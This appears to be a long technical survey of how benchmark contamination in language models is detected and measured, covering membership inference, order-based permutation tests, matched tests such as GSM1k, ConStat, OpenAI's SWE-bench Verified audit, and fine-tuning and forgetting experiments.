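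Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's output whether its training data included a particular text. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text. The best known is Min-K%, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced. It rests on the assumption that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. For a text x made of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the score is

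Min-K%(x) = (1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers only the K% of tokens that the model found least likely, and N is the number of those tokens.

Suppose a question has ten tokens and K is 20, so only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4. A higher score, meaning one closer to zero, suggests that the model has seen the text. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% to argue that its own test questions are largely new, but it states this rule backwards.

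The tester also has to choose the score above which a text counts as seen, and the right threshold depends on the text. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts as seen when they are made of common words. Min-K%++ refines the method by adjusting for how probable the alternative tokens were at each point, but it needs probabilities for the model's entire vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

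Researchers usually measure such methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4% on a benchmark called WikiMIA, and it worked better with larger models and longer texts. But *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that WikiMIA, which consists of Wikipedia pages about events, labels pages as seen or unseen by their dates. A method could therefore do well by detecting differences between older and newer pages, even if it can't tell whether the model was trained on them.

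Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. This was partly because the models had made very few passes over a huge dataset, so a single text left little trace. It was also because unseen texts often share much of their content with texts in the training data, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Small edits to a text also changed the results considerably.

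Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) tested Min-K% on five open models with texts of several lengths. The method's average detection scores ranged from about 56 to 62 on original texts and from about 53 to 58 on paraphrases.

More powerful attacks require far more access. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters to learn how a text's presence in the training data changes a model's probabilities. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider would struggle to run this attack on a closed commercial model, since it requires training comparable models on comparable data.

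Pooling evidence is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership inference can work when the tester combines weak signals from many documents. This might suit benchmarks, which contain hundreds of questions, although questions are much shorter than documents. A negative result for a single question is almost no evidence that the question was absent from the training data.

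### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Membership inference is even less reliable for detecting contamination from reinforcement learning. Pretraining and instruction tuning directly raise the probability of the training text, which is what most of these methods measure. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers that the model generates itself, so the model can benefit from a test question without assigning its wording a higher probability. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), apparently the first systematic study of the problem, attributes the failure of existing methods to this change of objective. It proposes a detection method, Self-Critique, and a benchmark for testing such methods on contamination that happens only during reinforcement learning. The problem arises in practice, since the ZebraLogic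 puzzles in Olmo 3's data were in its reinforcement learning set.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten detection methods on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one experiment, the researchers put test questions into the fine-tuning data of a base model. The methods could detect this at first, but further reinforcement learning on clean questions hid the evidence. Since such training is a normal next step, a developer could hide contamination without meaning to.

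In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model that could already reason well on test questions with written-out reasoning, as the last step of its training. The detection methods then found barely any evidence of this. People checking for overlap usually have only the questions and answers to work with, because developers don't release the reasoning they trained the model on. Finding no trace of a test in a current reasoning model is therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

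### Testing for the published order

A model trained on a benchmark file may learn the order of the questions as well as the questions themselves. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistical test for this learned order. The test requires the model's probabilities but not its training data or parameters.

Their test assumes that the questions are exchangeable, which means that any order was as likely as any other when the benchmark's makers wrote the file. A model that never saw the file then has no reason to favour the published order. The tester strings the questions together in that order, computes the log-probability of the whole text, and repeats this for m random shuffles. The p-value is

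p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose the tester tries 999 shuffles and the published order ranks above all of them. Then p = (0 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.001. If the model never saw the file and the questions are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 orders is equally likely to rank first, so the published order would rank first in one test in a thousand on average. The result is strong evidence that the model saw the file, but it does not mean the probability that it did is 99.9%. That probability also depends on how plausible contamination was beforehand and on how many tests were run. The p-value also doesn't measure how much contamination raised the model's score.

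If a file numbers its questions or groups them by topic, a model that never saw it may still assign a higher probability to the published order, so the result would be weak evidence of overlap. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the subject files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, had this problem. As a control, they ran their test on BioMedLM, a model that was trained only on biomedical literature and so could not have seen the benchmarks.

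With m shuffles, the simple version of the test cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), even if the model assigns the published order a much higher probability than any shuffled order. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which splits the file into blocks of adjacent questions and shuffles the questions only within each block. For each block, it compares the log-probability of the published order with the average over the shuffled orders. A t-test then checks whether the differences are positive on average. If the published order is slightly but consistently more probable across 50 blocks, the p-value can be extremely small.

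To find out how sensitive the test is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each repeated a different number of times. Some of the results:

| Test set | Copies in training data | p, whole file shuffled | p, shuffled in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
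| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The test missed every file that appeared once and caught every file that appeared ten times or more. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. A larger model might memorize a single copy better, but Oren and colleagues did not show this.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result, which they describe as borderline, was p = 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. They ran 28 tests, covering seven single-file benchmarks for each model, and at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about 3% of the time.

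A negative result makes it unlikely that the training data contained many verbatim copies of the file in its original order. The model may still have seen a single copy, the same questions in a different order, or paraphrases. The test is also impossible if the company that runs the model does not disclose the probabilities the model assigns to a supplied text.

### Writing a matching new test

Another approach is to write new questions that closely resemble those in an old benchmark and see whether a model scores lower on them. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models. They kept it private so that it would not enter training data.

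The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. The annotators matched the number of steps in the GSM8K problems, and Zhang and colleagues discarded some problems so that the size of the answers would match too. They showed 19 other annotators sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. These annotators picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 scored about the same on both tests.

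The largest drop was 8%. A summary on Scale AI's website gives 13%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper. Two model families, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's open models, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, so a drop does not mean that a model had only memorised answers. The strongest models, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, showed little or no drop.

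For a model that gets about 70% right, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 3.6 points between tests of this size. The consistent pattern within a model family is therefore more convincing than any single gap.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the gaps came from memorised test questions. They computed the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions and compared it with the model's drop in score on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, which suggests that memorisation contributed to the gaps but leaves much of them unexplained. One model had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions relatively low probability. Its developers had used a reward model trained on step-by-step solutions, which may have passed on information about the right reasoning. Other developers may have trained on data similar to GSM8K, or released whichever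 version of a model scored best on it.

The developers of the Llemma models found a very small number of GSM8K examples in the training data, yet the models scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. So finding no gap between the two scores is good evidence that memorised questions did not inflate the GSM8K score much, but weak evidence that the training data was free of GSM8K examples.

The strongest models may show little or no gap because their developers filtered the data well, or because the models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and they doubt that the company filtered the data more carefully for that model alone. High scores also limit the possible gap, since a model that solves 96% of new problems can gain at most four points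 from having seen the old ones.

A matched test cannot detect task contamination if practice on similar problems raises scores equally on the original test and the matched one. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K might do just as well on GSM1k, whose writers imitated that style. A model that scores equally well on both may therefore still generalise only shallowly.

### Correcting for difficulty with other models

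Most new tests will not match the old one so closely in difficulty. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) correct for this by comparing a model with a group of reference models. They also criticise the GSM1k study for having no statistical test and suggest that slight differences between the two sets of problems may explain part of the gaps.

Their method, ConStat, starts by giving the reference models both the old and the new benchmark. It matches the models' scores by rank and fits a smooth curve, H, that converts a score on the new benchmark into the score one would expect on the old one. The estimated inflation for another model is then

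δ = score on the old benchmark − H(score on the new benchmark).

In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the new benchmark, which converts to an expected 37% on the old one. It actually gets 72% on the old benchmark, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. ConStat tests whether chance could explain the difference by repeatedly resampling both the questions and the reference models, which gives p = 0.0001 here.

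The kind of failure ConStat can detect depends on the new benchmark. Reworded versions of the old questions reveal models that know the exact wording. New questions of the same kind reveal gains limited to the questions in the test. A different benchmark of the same ability reveals shallow generalisation, but differences in format can produce a false alarm. For example, using MathQA, another set of arithmetic problems, as the new benchmark, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's score on GSM8K was inflated by 36 points. But Phi-2 had to choose between options immediately on MathQA, whereas it could work through the problem first on GSM8K.

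Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. Using new questions of the same kind, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 usable models. The best of the other methods detected 71%, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be clean, which an outsider would not have. ConStat's estimates of how much the training inflated scores also closely matched the measured values. However, these models had trained directly on a single benchmark, which probably leaves clearer effects than a few copies scattered through pretraining data.

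ConStat estimated that Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K was inflated by about 8 points. Oren and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found no significant evidence that it assigned higher probability to the examples in their published order (p = 0.507). The two results are compatible, because training on paraphrases or similar problems can inflate a score without teaching the model the order of the examples.

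ConStat uses a different definition of contamination, in which Dekoninck and colleagues call a model contaminated only if its score is inflated and the gain does not carry over to the new benchmark. A model that saw every test question still counts as clean if it would have done equally well without them. Contamination common to all the reference models also cancels out of the comparison. A negative result therefore supports ranking a model against its peers, but not a claim that the task was unseen.

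### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that it had helped create. Each problem comes from a public software project. The model reads the project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes.

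OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter with a specific name that the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

To probe for leakage more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each problem's description, its original human-written fix and its hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could adapt its approach. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases.

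The published examples vary in how strongly they indicate overlap. Gemini received only a problem's identification number and produced the substance of the description, the exact change to the code and its line numbers, which it could hardly have guessed. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but those lines were in the project's public code until the fix deleted them, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing part of the description. That part indicated most of what the fix had to do, but it left out one condition that the model got right.

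These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish an overall contamination rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also points to a possible strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since leakage can make rival models look better. However, OpenAI found the same problem in its own model.

Separately, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that were hard for o3. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of all 500.

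Leakage raises scores, while tests that reject correct work lower them. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was below that limit, so it does not prove on its own that any model benefited from leakage.

They also interact, because inside knowledge helps most when a test is unfair. For example, one hidden test imports a function by a name that isn't in the description. A good programmer who has never seen the original fix would probably fail, but a model that remembers the name could pass. Passing such a test therefore suggests leakage, while failing it is only weak evidence of whether the model can program.

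A benchmark with less leakage can still have bad tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. But a later audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

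## Measuring how far overlap raises a score

Finding test questions in a model's training data does not show how much they raised its score. The model might have answered them correctly anyway, or learned nothing lasting from them. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, for example, contained ZebraLogic test puzzles. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after instruction tuning, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last rise probably came from training on the test puzzles. But the previous stage added 10.4 points, and they found no copies of the puzzles in its data. Reinforcement learning might have added its 4.5 points without the copies too.

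### Training the same model twice

To measure the effect, researchers train two models that differ only in whether the training data includes the overlapping text. Let yᵢ be 1 if the contaminated model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let y*ᵢ be the same for the clean model. On a test of n questions, contamination has inflated the score by

(1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − y*ᵢ).

Nobody can calculate how far overlap raises a released model's score without an otherwise identical model trained on data that excludes the test examples, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately add test examples to a model's training data.

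In a more informative version of the experiment, researchers contaminate the training data with only half of a benchmark. They then compare the two models on the seen half, the unseen half and a control benchmark. Suppose the baker problem from earlier is in the seen half and a problem about eggs is in the unseen half. If the contaminated model improves only on the baker problem, it has probably memorised it. If it also improves on the egg problem, it has learned something about problems of that kind. If it improves on another publisher's word problems as well, it may simply have become better at arithmetic.

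Some researchers avoid an extra training run by comparing a single contaminated model's scores on the seen and unseen halves of the test. This measures memorisation of particular questions, but it misses any gain that both halves share.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, MBPP or ZebraLogic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the reasoning for each training item.

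The MuSR items were 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each, so guessing gets 50%. The benchmark's makers generated each story from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. Spiesberger and colleagues used these trees to make semantic duplicates at several distances from the original. For the closest, they made a new story from the same tree, and for the most distant, they also changed all the facts about the innocent suspect. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. "Similar text" means the non-duplicate passages in Olmo 3's training data with the highest embedding similarity to the test.

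| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | TrueDetective |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic: new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Semantic: innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar text | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **MBPP** | | | HumanEval |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
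| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | ARC-Challenge |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic: paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Semantic: paraphrased, clues shuffled, categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by 20 points or more on unseen mysteries and by about as much on seen ones, so recalling particular mysteries contributed almost nothing. After training on exact duplicates, the seen and unseen halves differed by only 0.6 points, so comparing them would have missed nearly the whole effect. The control stayed flat, which fits shallow generalisation.

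It is less clear that the duplicates raised scores on the unseen half because they were duplicates. For an unseen mystery, a duplicate of some other mystery is just a solved example of the same task. New mysteries from the same generator might have helped equally, even if they matched no test item, but the experiment did not test this. The results for similar text don't answer the question either, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery.

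The score also depended on which model wrote the reasoning in the training examples. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote it instead of Claude, the fine-tuned model reached only 81% to 83%. The baseline in the table had no fine-tuning, so the gain includes anything the fine-tuned model learned from Claude's way of reasoning.

On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly produced memorisation, with a gain of 16.6 points on seen problems and 2.4 on unseen ones. Semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen problems by 7.2 points, but they raised HumanEval, the control, by 11.7, so the gain isn't shallow generalisation. The model may have learned better programming from the alternative solutions, which Claude had written with a comment above each line of code. The 7.2-point gain could also be chance, because each score has a standard error of 3.4 points and the difference between two scores has a standard error of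 about 4.8.

On ZebraLogic, fine-tuning on exact duplicates raised accuracy on both halves of the test, while paraphrases had almost no effect. Fine-tuning on puzzles that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles, and Claude's reasoning about them, differed too much from the test. Fine-tuning on similar text lowered accuracy even more, so an untuned model is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of duplicates. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were also in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

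### A more realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran a better-controlled experiment, with a clean run and a lower concentration of duplicates. They based that concentration on their estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP problem.

They applied this rate to MuSR. The clean run used 10,000 ordinary instruction-tuning examples. In the contaminated run, 500 semantic duplicates replaced 500 of these examples, with four duplicates for each of 125 seen mysteries. Each seen mystery therefore had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, but duplicates made up 5% of the data in total. A third run used four exact copies of each seen mystery instead. The researchers trained three base models for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries was as follows:

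| Model | Before | Clean run | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates | p, semantic against clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 0.009 |

Semantic duplicates thus added 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models. The Olmo 3 result is the weakest. Halfway through training, the clean run scored 57.4% and the contaminated run 56.5%. The clean run's score then fell back to about the level of guessing, and that drop accounts for more than half of the final gap. The contaminated run's final score is only five points above the clean run's halfway score. The p-value of 0.037 would also not be significant after a standard correction for testing three models, since 3 × 0.037 is 0.11.

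Both Qwen results remain significant after that correction, and their clean runs improved during training, so a falling baseline cannot explain them. All the p-values come from comparing the runs mystery by mystery, so they account for chance differences between mysteries but not between training runs. The drop in Olmo 3's clean run suggests that a run's score can shift by several points from one checkpoint to another.

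The evidence that these gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they are real. The control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on it, where guessing gets about 24%. The model's score on such a hard test might not rise even if its reasoning had improved somewhat. The contaminated Qwen3 model did improve modestly on TrueDetective.

The amount of duplication is also debatable. The web has many near equivalents of MBPP's simple exercises, but the search found none for MuSR's mysteries. If each of the 257 problems in MBPP's cleaned-up test set had 4 different duplicates per 10,000 texts, about 10% of all the training text would duplicate an MBPP problem. That is hard to believe unless many texts duplicate several problems at once. The 10 to 11 points are best read as the effect of devoting 5% of a small fine-tuning set to one benchmark, not as the typical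 inflation of a published score.

The experiment also showed that anyone looking for memorised questions would find contamination from exact copies but probably miss contamination from semantic duplicates. After training on exact copies, the two Qwen models answered 99% to 100% of the seen mysteries correctly, at least 25 points above their scores on the unseen ones. After training on semantic duplicates, the difference was under five points.

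### When a model forgets the test

Fine-tuning experiments put the duplicates near the end of training, when the model has little time to forget them. A test that leaks into pretraining may raise the score much less.

One reason is that a model can retain an answer without using it. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) pretrained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from classification tests, then fine-tuned it on each task. They defined *memorisation* as how much better the pretrained model filled in the labels of seen test items than of unseen ones, and *exploitation* as how much more accurately the fine-tuned model classified seen items than unseen ones. With 100 copies of a sentiment test among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation was 15% but exploitation was under 1%. With 200 copies among 60 million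 tokens, memorisation rose to about 60% and exploitation to nearly 40%.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied models closer to today's, with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the pretraining data between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 questions out. They first filtered out near-duplicate questions, which many benchmarks contain, so that training on one question would not give away the answer to another.

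They measured training length in "Chinchillas". One Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount a model needs by a rule of thumb. At one Chinchilla, the largest model scored 52.1% on questions absent from its training data, 67.6% on those that appeared four times and 95.4% on those that appeared 144 times. Longer training shrank the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question added 18 points at two Chinchillas but no detectable amount at 15. When all the copies came early in training, five more Chinchillas of new text removed even the effect of 144 copies. Many current models are trained for more than ten Chinchillas.

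Complete forgetting required new text; when the researchers kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off partway. They also tested forgetting in the larger OLMo-7B by inserting four benchmarks four times each partway through its pretraining. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies what remains of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. After T steps at a constant learning rate, the remaining fraction is

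(1 − γλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−γλT).

Bordt and colleagues found in experiments that models forgot questions even faster than this. They estimate from the training settings that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are a rough guide, because early data can still influence what a model learns later.

Other pretraining studies broadly agree. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and confirmed that models forget, although the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched clean and contaminated models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data, and that models can forget a text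 they stop encountering. Leaks late in training are a greater risk to scores. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, reports that leaking full test sets at that stage substantially affected final scores.

This reassuring evidence does not cover shallow generalisation. Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting in their small models by comparing scores on seen and unseen questions from the same benchmarks. The models forgot particular questions, but shallow generalisation would have raised scores on both groups, so the comparison could not detect it.

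### Memorising solutions in small models

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests that require written solutions. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition math problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without MATH, while about 100 copies raised them to the maximum. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them.

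This seems to conflict with the MuSR results, where training on reworded mysteries helped with new ones, but the models differ a great deal. The clean versions of these small models could solve almost no competition problems, so practice had little existing skill to build on. The Qwen and Olmo models were over 20 times larger and had already learned to follow a long story.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that random sampling makes a model less able to recite a memorised solution, since one unusual token can make the model depart from it. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a less likely token. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A similarly large drop in a released model would suggest memorisation, though a small drop would not rule it out.

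### Forgotten questions can come back

A contaminated base model that scores no better than an otherwise identical clean model may still have an advantage after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests into the first 2 billion of 25 billion tokens. Scores jumped, then fell back to roughly the level of the clean models.

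The researchers next trained both versions on the benchmarks' training questions, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models moved ahead again, by up to 4 points, and by more than 2 in all but one case. As with the GSM1k gaps, the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single gap, especially since the error bars don't include variation between training runs.

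To see whether these gains carried over, Kocyigit and Yildirim calculated

d = (contaminated − clean on the leaked test) − (contaminated − clean on the control).

A positive d means the leak helped more on the leaked test than on the control. After training on worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, smaller gains also appeared on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which the researchers take as a sign of more general learning. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so the contaminated models had already seen similar questions. The gain on HumanEval, a separate programming test, is better evidence of wider learning.

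### Correcting a contaminated score

Removing leaked questions and scoring the model on the rest, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, works only if the leaked questions are as difficult as the others. Suppose that 30 of a test's 100 questions leaked, all of them hard. A model that had never seen them would solve 56 of the other 70 and 6 of the hard ones, for a score of 62%. If the same model had memorised the 30 answers, it would score 86%. Removing the leaked questions gives 56 out of 70, or 80%, which is still 18 points too high.

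*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a harsher correction. It examines base models that, after answering one benchmark question, write out others from the same test with their correct answers, in one case reproducing a typo. Its "Anti-Hack" score counts a question as wrong whenever a leak is detected. In the example this gives 56%, which is too low because the clean model would have solved six of the leaked questions. The score is a cautious bound that depends on detecting the leaks, and it does not measure how much leakage added.

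Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, estimate the clean score instead. For each question they combine two predictions, the probability c that it leaked and the probability q that a clean model would get it right. The question then contributes

c · q + (1 − c) · y,

where y is 1 if the actual model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. If the question almost certainly leaked, the estimate relies on q, and if it almost certainly didn't, it relies on the model's own answer. To calibrate c, the developer deliberately adds some test questions to the training data at known rates, and ten can be enough. Estimating q takes far more data.

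The researchers tested this method on the Hubble models, whose clean twins show what the score would be without contamination. Their predictors were nearly perfect at recognising questions that had appeared 64 or more times in the training data, but barely better than guessing for those that had appeared once. The method also counts any benefit to other questions as legitimate generalisation, so it would not remove a gain on unseen questions like the one found with MuSR.

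### Choosing a control benchmark

A control is useful only if its score would rise if the ability really improved. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a test from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance. The score also needs room to rise, so a test that the model has nearly mastered is as unsuitable as one it can't do. A researcher can check a control directly by training the model on good material that overlaps with neither test. If this improves the ability but the control score doesn't rise, the control is not sensitive enough.

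A control can also be too far from its target or too close to it. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles without improving on ARC-Challenge. GSMPlus is too close to GSM8K because its questions derive from GSM8K's. The control should also use the same answer format as the target, and its questions should be absent from the training data.

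Small controls can miss real changes. Each HumanEval score in the MBPP experiment has a standard error of almost 4 points, so a true improvement of 10 points could be mistaken for chance variation.

With a suitable control and a matched clean run, the results can be read as follows:

| Seen items | Unseen items | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Flat | Flat | The model memorised particular questions |
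| Rise | Rise | Flat | Shallow generalisation |
| Rise | Rise | Rise | Wider learning, or overlap with the control as well |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | No detectable effect at this dose and stage of training |
| Fall | Fall | Flat or fall | The added training data did harm |

If a base model's scores do not change, the comparison needs repeating after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because the advantage may return. If all three scores rise, the duplicates may have taught the model a real skill, and its benchmark score may fairly reflect its ability. The score would still be poor evidence of zero-shot transfer, because the model learned that skill by training on the task.

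## Comparing models that practised the test task to different degrees

Training on the test task, such as adding multiple-choice exercises because a benchmark is multiple-choice, can raise a model's score even if the training data contains no test questions or paraphrases of them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They are concerned that the practice distorts comparisons, since two equally able models can score very differently if only one has practised the task. They don't consider it cheating, and they doubt that anyone could reliably detect or forbid it.

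### How practice gets into pretraining

Some developers openly add task-like material to their training data. Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of pretraining data by their effect on benchmark scores, which favours mixtures with more text resembling the tests, even though it adds no test questions.

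*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more explicit method. The researchers score documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a small classifier to predict those scores for the whole collection, and by default keep the best-scoring tenth of the text. In an earlier version of their own paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" pretraining datasets may do well largely because they contain more test-task data.

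Screening the training data for test questions does not solve this problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, including items from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. It looked for copied passages, near-duplicates and matches in meaning. This screen was more thorough than most of the filters described earlier, but even a perfect one would leave many command-line exercises in the training data.

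### The gap between older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began around then to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Every prompt included five solved examples, so the scores are few-shot.

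To compare models fairly, the researchers had to allow for the amount of computation that went into each. They estimated it as

C ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. They then fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy it would get by guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The point of emergence, c_e, is the value of log C below which more compute does not improve accuracy. Above it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The last term, ε, is random variation.

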